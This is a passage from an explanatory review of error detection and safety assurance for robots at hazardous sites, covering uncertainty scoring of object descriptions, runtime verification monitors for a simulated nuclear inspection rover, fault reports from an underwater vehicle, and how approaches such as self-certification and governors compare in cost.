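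If two descriptions have a similarity of c, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and their arrows both have length 1, the square of the area the arrows span is 1 − c². A similarity of 0.99 gives about 0.02, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. With three descriptions, the system uses the volume in the same way. It adds a tiny constant to the result to keep the calculation stable, then takes the logarithm as the uncertainty score. The system also makes an arrow longer when the model's confidence in its wording was low, which raises the score.

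If an object's score is above a threshold, the system chooses up to two more pictures in which the object is large and near the centre, and has the model describe those too. A language model then combines all the descriptions into one. Its instructions are to prefer the later descriptions where they conflict with the first three. If the first three conflict with each other and the later ones do not settle it, the instructions are to keep both possibilities. In one case, the model's first three descriptions of a distant animal sculpture were a person with a lanyard, a landscape painting and a mannequin in a coat. From closer pictures, it described the sculpture as a giraffe and as a horse, and the final description kept both.

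Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 18,298 objects in recordings from an outdoor driving dataset. They had chosen the threshold on separate data to flag the most uncertain 20% of objects, but in the test it flagged 34.6%. A threshold that suits one set of recordings can behave quite differently on another. A clouded window would cause the same problem for conformal prediction.

The best-known result is that the system resolved about 92% of the ambiguities. Science X's *Chimney or squirrel?*, which republishes MIT's November 2026 announcement, gives this as a share of all the objects in the robot's environment, but the paper gives it as 92.3% of the objects that the system had flagged as uncertain. An object counted as resolved when its uncertainty score fell below the threshold, and nobody checked these results against what the objects really were.

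The score can also fall without real progress. If two descriptions have a similarity of 0.5, the squared area is 0.75. If the system adds a third description with a similarity of 0.5 to each of them, the squared volume is only 0.5, so the score falls although the descriptions disagree as much as before. Zhang and colleagues rescale the scores before they report them, but the published formula does not adjust for the number of descriptions. Some of the improvement may therefore come only from adding descriptions.

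The share of resolved objects was 34.2% when the system gave extra descriptions to objects with poor pictures, and 5.6% when it chose objects at random. Both alternatives left many of the uncertain objects without an extra description, so they had little chance of matching the 92% reached with the uncertainty score. The comparison shows that the score directs the extra work to the intended objects, but not that the new descriptions are right.

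Other tests compared answers with the truth. Zhang and colleagues used the maps to answer questions about what the robot had seen, and accuracy rose from 71.1% with DAAAM to 76.1% with UQ-DAAAM. The best rival method reached 74.3%. The average error in an object's position fell from about 42 metres to 38, but on the longest recordings it rose from 53 to 59. They also tested the uncertainty score on three sets of questions about ordinary photographs. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher score 75% to 85% of the time.

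The system can still settle on a wrong description. For one flagged object, a bicycle rack, the extra picture was clearer than the first three, but the model described the rack as a phone booth with a sliding glass door, and the uncertainty score fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several pictures can support the same mistake. If the first three descriptions of an object are wrong in the same way, the system may never flag it.

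They also prove that a better picture is at least as likely to lower the uncertainty score as a worse one. But this result depends mostly on the assumption that better pictures tend to produce descriptions that are more confident and agree more with the earlier ones. The proof also covers only the score, not whether the description is true.

The glovebox pipe would probably pass the check, because three pictures taken through the clouded part of the window could easily all be described as scrap metal. UQ-DAAAM chooses among pictures that the robot has already taken, so it cannot move the camera to a clear part of the window. Science X reports that the MIT researchers are working on using uncertainty to decide which places a robot should revisit. That would be more useful here because the robot would collect new evidence.

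Timing could also be a problem. The announcement describes a robot that updates its memory as it moves. The system processed images faster than the cameras supplied them, but in the published tests it requested the extra descriptions only while shutting down at the end of a recording. A robot that worked this way would act on the old description until it shut down.

### What the tests leave out

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the robots failed in 16% to 60% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. An industrial robot that failed this often would soon be taken out of service. If failures were rarer, a much larger share of the same detector's alerts would be false alarms.

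The experiments also took place in simulators and laboratories or used existing recordings. Grislain and colleagues created their mismatches by pairing successful runs with the wrong instructions. This is a sensible way to get many examples with little effort, but real mistakes may have causes that no one thought to include, such as a dirty lens, a loose cable or an object the designers did not know about.

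Most of the robot tasks were too short to include errors that develop slowly, such as a position estimate that drifts over several hours or a camera lens that gets dirtier over several weeks. Conformal prediction could hide such a change. If a team replaced its 99 recorded runs with newer ones every month, the threshold would rise along with the scores, and the detector would treat each month's slightly worse performance as normal.

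The detectors also tend to share equipment with the robot. Hide-and-Seek uses the same camera and model as the movements it checks. A separate judge uses a different model but may receive the same pictures, and UQ-DAAAM uses one model for all its descriptions of an object. Backup programs often fail on the same difficult cases as the main program, and there is little reason to expect learned detectors to differ. None of the three studies measured how often the detector and the robot were wrong for the same reason, or added a different kind of sensor, such as a scale or a radiation detector.

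All these methods need someone to know which runs really succeeded. A simulator records exactly where every object is, and in a laboratory a person can walk over and look. At a remote site, the team may have only the robot's report. If the robot puts a contaminated pipe in the scrap container and nobody notices, the run will be recorded as a success, and the detector may later learn from it as an example of a good run.

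Such runs can also make the alert threshold too high. Suppose that five of the 99 "successful" runs contained unnoticed errors, and that the detector correctly gave them the five highest scores. The 95th smallest score would then belong to one of these errors. A new error would have to score higher than that to set off an alert, so the detector would miss many errors even though it gave them high scores. A later radiation survey of the scrap container could reveal the mistakes, and the team could then remove those runs and recalculate the threshold.

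## Trials and assurance of robots at hazardous sites

The robots in the detector tests moved mugs and cubes, and a person could walk over and check whether they had succeeded. Engineers often cannot do this at a nuclear plant or on the seabed. They have to decide whether to trust a robot before they have much evidence of how it behaves there. Assurance means giving operators and regulators good reason to believe that a robot is safe and reliable enough to use.

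Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) describe the available methods in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, drawing on their work in three British research hubs for nuclear, offshore and space robots. They cover only robots that look at things without handling them, which excludes the glovebox robot, but it raises many of the same problems.

### Testing a robot somewhere else

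Engineers can test a robot in a simulation, in a staged trial with real equipment, or in real operation. They would learn most from real operation, but they cannot test a Mars rover on Mars before they send it there. For a nuclear robot, they can build a copy of the plant without the radiation and test whether the robot can find its way around. Fisher and colleagues point out that the cameras and laser scanners may still fail under the radiation in the real plant. Testing them under radiation is expensive and could endanger the researchers. A cheaper option is to write software that gradually degrades a sensor's readings during a laboratory test, although the engineers must know how radiation would degrade them.

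A physical test can never be repeated exactly, because the robot's battery, its wear and the temperature all change. Simulations are easy to repeat, and a large computer can run billions of variations. But a simulated sensor fails only in the ways someone has programmed.

Different tests can reveal different errors. Fisher and colleagues describe a project in which a robot handed objects to people. Simulations showed that the gripper sometimes dropped the object, while experiments with people showed that some sensors failed to register things that were there. The researchers could use both findings to improve their simulator and their mathematical model of the robot. A proof about the earlier model would not have covered the sensor errors.

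### A rule for a nuclear inspection robot

Runtime verification checks a running system's behaviour against a formally written rule. Engineers use it because they cannot predict everything a robot will meet. According to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), the method gives precise information about what a system did but covers only the situations that occur.

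*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies its verification method to a simulated four-wheeled rover that inspects 12 points in a simulated nuclear waste store. One program estimates the rover's position, another drives it, and a third converts each radiation reading to a colour, with green for readings below 120, orange from 120 up to 250, and red for anything higher. A decision-making program called the agent then chooses what the rover does next. These are not real safety limits. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022), which uses the same kind of simulated rover, describes 250 as an arbitrary number chosen for demonstration.

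One of the agent's rules, in words, is that whenever the status is orange or red, the agent must send the rover to the exit. A simplified version in logic is

□ (status ∈ {orange, red} → command = move(exit)).

The box means "always", the symbol ∈ means "is one of", and the arrow means "if … then". The full rule also sends the rover to the exit when it has no more points to inspect.

An "if … then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The monitor therefore checks for any moment when the status is orange or red and the command is not "move to the exit". In this invented log, it finds one at the third step.

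| Step | Inspection point | Reading | Status | Command | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 45 | Green | Move to point 4 | Rule holds |
| 2 | 4 | 90 | Green | Move to point 5 | Rule holds |
| 3 | 5 | 180 | Orange | Move to point 6 | Rule broken |

Once a rover breaks a rule that must hold at every step, nothing it does later can change the finding that it broke the rule. But no log of a mission in progress can prove that the rule will always hold, because the rover might break it at the next step.

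A monitor needs a rule that requires an immediate response or sets a deadline. Before running the agent, the rover's designers checked its program against a looser rule, which required the rover to head for the exit "eventually" after a dangerous reading. That rule works for a design check, in which software examines every way the program could run. But a monitor could never report that the rover had broken it, because a rover that has ignored a dangerous reading for an hour might still leave in the next minute.

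Translating a rule into logic can also change its meaning. Under the plain-English requirements, the simulated rover should continue inspecting unless the radiation is "red", but under the formal rule it must also go back when the status is orange. At a reading of 180, a rover that followed the English version would break the formal rule. The monitor checks only the formal rule, so a person has to notice that the two versions differ.

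The designers found a similar gap themselves. They wanted the rover to inspect every point, so they wrote a rule that after arriving at a point, it must eventually inspect. But the "inspect" action did not specify a location, so the rover could skip inspecting point 4 and still satisfy the rule by inspecting point 5. They added a check that the agent held a "belief", an entry in its memory, that it had inspected each point. The program adds this entry after giving the command to inspect, so the agent could record the belief even if the sensor were dead.

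A monitor can report violations or prevent them. Fisher and colleagues describe ROSMonitoring, a tool that intercepts messages between a robot's programs and passes on only those that obey the rules. In the log above, it could stop the command "move to point 6" from reaching the wheels. But it would not issue the correct command, so the rover would stay where the reading was 180 until something sent it to the exit.

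### When the reading itself is wrong

Suppose the true radiation level at point 5 is 180, but a faulty sensor reads 80. The status is green, so the "if" part of the rule is false and the rule holds whatever the rover does. The monitor correctly finds no violation in the log, but the rover drives on through radiation that should have sent it back. If the sensor instead read 180 when the true level was 80, the rover would go to the exit unnecessarily.

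Monitors can also miss an impossible reading, such as −1 from a failed radiation sensor. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, each program has a contract of assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The radiation program's contract assumes that readings are never negative, and its guarantees cover only readings of zero or more. The simple model of that program labels any number below 120 as green, so it can label −1 as green without breaking a guarantee. No monitor checks the assumption, because the tool that generates the monitors uses only the guarantees.

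The designers left the assumptions out partly because one program's guarantees usually cover the next program's assumptions. They acknowledge that this does not work for inputs from the outside world, and suggest that monitoring those assumptions could help. A rule that readings must be zero or more would catch the −1 but not a reading of 80 in place of 180, because 80 is a plausible value.

Even an accurate sensor can give a misleading reading if the rover is in the wrong place. The designers sent the simulated rover to random locations 47 times, and it stopped 21.4 centimetres from its target on average. They had allowed a tolerance of 25 centimetres and concluded that the driving program met its contract, although the worst error was 43 centimetres. (The published standard deviation of 4 millimetres can't be right if the errors ranged from 8 to 43 centimetres. Four centimetres would fit.)

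An error of that size could matter near a small radioactive source, because radiation intensity falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a source is 50 centimetres from the planned stopping point and would give a reading of 300 there. If the rover stops 43 centimetres further away, the reading is 300 × (50/93)², or about 87. The status is green instead of red, and the exit rule still holds. In the simulation, the designers could compare the rover's estimated position with its true one. A real rover would have only its own estimate unless the site had another way to locate it.

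Readings can be missing or ambiguous rather than wrong. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors treat anything absent from the log as false. In their simulated example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste, and its monitor cannot always distinguish a cut from a rust stain, or gamma radiation from other kinds. The first two barrels each have a cut and gamma radiation, but the log records neither the cuts nor the radiation. The rover turns back for decontamination at the second barrel.

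The standard monitor gets two rules wrong. It raises a false alarm that the rover abandoned its mission without detecting gamma radiation. It also confirms that the rover found an undamaged barrel and moved on to the next, although the barrel was cut.

Ferrando and Malvone's monitor instead records each fact as known to be true, known to be false, or neither. If it cannot distinguish a cut from a stain, it treats them as a single fact, which is true only if both are present and false only if both are absent. For a barrel with a cut and no stain, this fact is neither true nor false, so the monitor returns "unknown" for both rules. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor gives a definite answer, a monitor with complete information would give the same one. But the proof requires everything in the log to be true, and the monitor would treat a wrong reading of 80 in the log as a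 known fact.

The monitor can also use limited resources to resolve uncertainties. In one example, identifying both the radiation and the marks on the barrels would take 5 units of resources at a time when only 3 are available. A monitor that can resolve only one of the two for the whole mission cannot determine whether the rover has broken a rule that depends on both. One that resolves the radiation first and the marks later finds that the rover has broken the rule.

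### Finding faults on long underwater missions

Underwater vehicles cannot receive GPS signals while submerged, and they often have little contact with their operators. When a glider surfaces, its software can compare its GPS position with its predicted position. A large difference may mean that something is wrong, or just that a current moved the glider.

Suppose a glider normally covers 6 kilometres in six hours but surfaces after covering only 4.5 kilometres in that time. The cause could be an opposing current of 0.25 kilometres an hour or barnacles that have slowed the glider by a quarter, and one leg of the journey is not enough to tell which. Over another six hours in the opposite direction, the glider would cover 7.5 kilometres if the cause was a current that has not changed, or 4.5 again if it was barnacles. A program that attributed every difference to the current would never report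 the barnacles.

On its 510th dive, the deep-sea research vehicle Sentry had trouble holding its course at speeds above 0.6 metres a second because an external methane sensor created more drag on one side than the other. It completed its survey, but its path wandered considerably. The operators decided to limit later surveys to 0.6 metres a second.

Thierauf and Scheutz (2026), in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed the reports on 445 of Sentry's dives, which together lasted about 5,400 hours and covered over 12,000 kilometres. To their knowledge, no published study has used a larger set of robot failures. The reports on 253 dives mentioned no problems. Something did not go as planned on the other 192 (43%), but only 24 dives failed to achieve their main purpose.

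Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, classified the reports. They agreed on 264 of 387 cases, and the researchers settled the other 123. GPT-4o was more likely than Claude Opus 4.7 to class a dive as a failure when something went wrong but the vehicle still did its job. The 43% also includes problems unrelated to the vehicle's reliability, such as bad weather that forced a change of plan.

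The vehicle's operators wrote the reports, so an error that neither they nor the vehicle noticed could be hidden among the 253 dives reported as problem-free. The study did not test a detector, so it gives no detection rate, but it does give an idea of how varied the faults are. Sensors flooded, duplicate programs kept sensor data from the navigation system, and people specified the wrong points to survey. According to Thierauf and Scheutz, hardware, software, the environment and human mistakes each caused a substantial share of the problems, and none caused a majority. A monitor that checked only the hardware would therefore miss many of them.

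Thierauf and Scheutz want robots to diagnose such problems and recover from them without an operator. They propose recording the cause of each failure, the conditions in which it occurs and its effect on the mission, in a form the robot's planning software can use. For instance, if switching on one power channel always cuts off the sensors, the robot could record that connection and plan its next task without that channel. It could also explain to the operator why it had refused a task.

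A robot's diagnosis of a fault has to be right to be useful. Thierauf and Scheutz describe a sensor that always stops working partway through a dive. The depth could be the cause, or someone may have set the sensor to switch off after a certain time. In that case, a robot that blamed the depth would avoid deep water unnecessarily, and the sensor would still switch off. They acknowledge that written reports are usually not enough to establish causes, and they have not yet built a working version of the monitoring and reasoning software.

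The robot also has to detect a problem before it can diagnose it. The classification includes failures that do not noticeably affect the robot's behaviour at the time, such as poor steering that slowly drains the battery. A robot could detect the steering problem by comparing its energy use with that of earlier dives. But that comparison would not reveal a chemical sensor giving wrong but plausible readings, because the robot would still follow its route and use the normal amount of energy.

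### Robots that certify themselves or one another

A 2018 article in *Nature* proposed that robots should certify their own safe operation. *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for offshore wind farms. Transporting engineers to the sites typically accounts for 80% of the cost of operating and maintaining these farms, and companies are planning new ones further from shore. Robots may therefore have to stay on site, with nobody there to inspect them before each job. A certificate issued on land cannot show that a motor has since worn out or that mist is affecting a camera.

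Mitchell and colleagues want a robot to assess its own health throughout a mission. Their system continuously updates digital models of the robot, its surroundings and the structure it is inspecting, and shares them with a remote operator. They demonstrated it on one commercially available robot inspecting a confined space, with sudden faults, gradual faults and unexpected events during the mission. They report that the system made the mission safer and more resilient.

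Self-certification should work best for faults that show up in the robot's own data, such as a falling battery voltage or a motor that draws too much current. It would not help much with a wrong label. The glovebox robot could correctly certify that its battery, motors and camera work while it puts the contaminated pipe in the scrap container.

Another robot could provide some of the missing information. Mitchell and colleagues include "corroboration" between robots among the aims of their design, though a demonstration with one robot could not test it. Researchers at the University of Glasgow are also interested in fleets of robots that check one another. In the waste store, a drone with its own positioning system could detect that the rover had stopped 43 centimetres from the right place, or take another radiation reading.

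Robots in a fleet can also share an error, like the two altimeters set to the wrong air pressure. For example, if the drone and the rover use the same faulty map, they may agree on the wrong position. If they disagree, the fleet, like DART's software, still needs a way to find out which is right.

Robots that work together do not necessarily check each other's work. Mitchell and colleagues mention a drone that surveys a structure and guides slower climbing robots to the places that need a closer look. This saves time, but if the drone overlooks a crack, the climbing robots may never go near it. They would check the drone's survey only if they also inspected some places it had judged sound.

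### Separate parts that people can check

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper from the British nuclear robotics hub RAIN, recommends building a robot from parts that engineers can check separately and checking the most critical parts most rigorously. It also recommends that, where software makes important decisions, people be able to see why it made them and verify that the software will choose correctly in all circumstances.

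Nobody can test a robot in every situation it might meet. If a small, separate program makes the decisions, engineers can examine all its possible choices mathematically, as the waste-store rover's designers did with their agent. This is much harder with a large neural network. The RAIN principles therefore recommend that a learned model should not control a robot's movements directly, and that a simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse should check the model's output first.

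Fisher and colleagues note that decision-making programs of this kind can be inflexible and take a lot of expert work to write. Engineers can prove that such a program tries to make the right decision with the information it has, but not what will happen in the outside world. To catch the mislabelled pipe, a governor in the glovebox would need evidence other than the label "scrap metal", such as a radiation reading.

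The two approaches overlap. The RAIN principles also recommend monitoring robots while they work, and Mitchell and colleagues also want a human operator to see what the robot is doing. Their supporters disagree about what should be the main basis of the safety case, the argument and evidence that a company uses to show that its system is safe. Self-certification is better for faults that develop during a mission, because no check before departure can find them. A separate, transparent program is better evidence about decisions, because outside experts can examine it without relying on the robot's assessment of itself. Neither approach solves the problem of a wrong reading unless the robot has another source of information.

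Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, generally sets safety goals and expects the company running a site to show how it will meet them, so a company cannot just point to a list of approved robot designs. The RAIN principles say that autonomous robots often need regulators' approval before use at hazardous sites, and advise developers to make each safety requirement traceable from the original document to the finished robot. Fisher and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which engineers turn the requirements in a system's safety document directly into runtime monitors. An inspector could then see which monitor enforces which requirement.

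A regulator may also want stronger evidence than a research project provides. The designers of the waste-store rover checked its position software by reading the code, partly because the simulated sensors had no noise, so a test would have revealed little. They suggest that regulatory approval might require testing a real robot on several routes to see whether its position estimate settles within a set time. Drones face similar demands. Mitchell and colleagues report that civil aviation authorities regard safety and reliability during flight as key obstacles to flying drones out of the operator's sight in 12 European countries.

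### Reading the operator's reaction

The operator is another source of information, separate from the robot's software. An early-stage project in 2026 aims to read an operator's brain signals for signs that he has recognised an error. If he saw the robot's arm reaching for the wrong object, for example, such a signal might stop the robot sooner than he could by finding and pressing a button.

But the method works only if the operator notices the error. If he looks at a blurred picture of the contaminated pipe and also takes it for scrap, the equipment has no recognition of an error to detect. The method could therefore speed up his response only to errors he notices. It could even do harm if the robot's software treated the absence of a signal as confirmation that the work was correct.

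### What the approaches cost

A monitor that checks simple rules needs little computing power. Ferrando and Malvone found that the time their monitor takes to check a log grows in proportion to the log's length, so each new event takes about the same time to check. Building a monitor from a complicated rule can take much longer, but engineers do that before the mission.

The extra computing can be a large increase in percentage terms but still take little time. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* cites a similar tool, RoboSC, that increased the average time of a control cycle by about 957%, or 33.5 microseconds. For a rover that makes ten decisions a second, that is about 0.03% of the time available for each decision.

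Additional sensors can shorten a mission, especially on a vehicle with a small battery. If a glider uses 1 watt on average and can stay at sea for 90 days, a sensor that uses another quarter of a watt would cut that to 72 days. Sending an operator the evidence to check a robot's report of its own health can also be slow. Over an underwater link that carries 1,000 bits a second, a 100-byte health report takes less than a second, but a one-megabyte picture takes more than two hours.

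The table compares the approaches by how they work, not by measured costs.

| Approach | Evidence so far | Extra sensors | Data link | Energy and computing | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules checked by a monitor | Simulated rover | None, if it relies on the robot's own readings | Only alerts, if it runs on the robot | Low | When a reading is too high or a limit is too strict |
| Diagnosis and recovery by the robot | Proposal based on operational dive reports | Depends on the faults to be diagnosed | Low | Moderate, for planning | Fewer, if the diagnosis is right |
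| Self-certification | Demonstration with one robot | Health sensors for parts such as motors and batteries | Regular updates for the operator | Moderate, because diagnosis runs all the time | When a healthy part seems faulty |
| Robots that check one another | One of the aims of a design tested with one robot | A second robot, preferably with different sensors | High, if they exchange pictures or maps | High, because another robot has to travel | When the robots disagree |
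| A separate governor | Recommended in the RAIN principles | At least one, to catch wrong labels | Low, if it runs on the robot | Low, apart from the sensor | When the governor rejects a correct action |
| Brain signals | Early-stage project | Equipment worn by the operator | High, because he needs prompt video | Low on the robot | When the equipment misreads a signal |

Needless stops may be the most serious problem for a robot that is hard to reach. If the waste-store rover had a 1% chance of a false orange reading at each of its 12 inspection points, it would needlessly abandon about 11% of its missions. Taking a second reading before leaving would reduce this to about 0.1% if the errors were independent. However, the rover would spend longer in the radiation whenever the first orange reading was correct, and a sensor with a constant fault would give the same wrong reading twice.

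Under a very cautious policy of abandoning a dive whenever anything departed from the plan, Sentry could have lost up to 168 dives that achieved their main purpose, or 38% of the total. Dives typically last between 12 and 24 hours, so each loss would have been substantial. For many faults a milder response is enough, such as the lower speed limit that Sentry's operators set after the trouble with the methane sensor.
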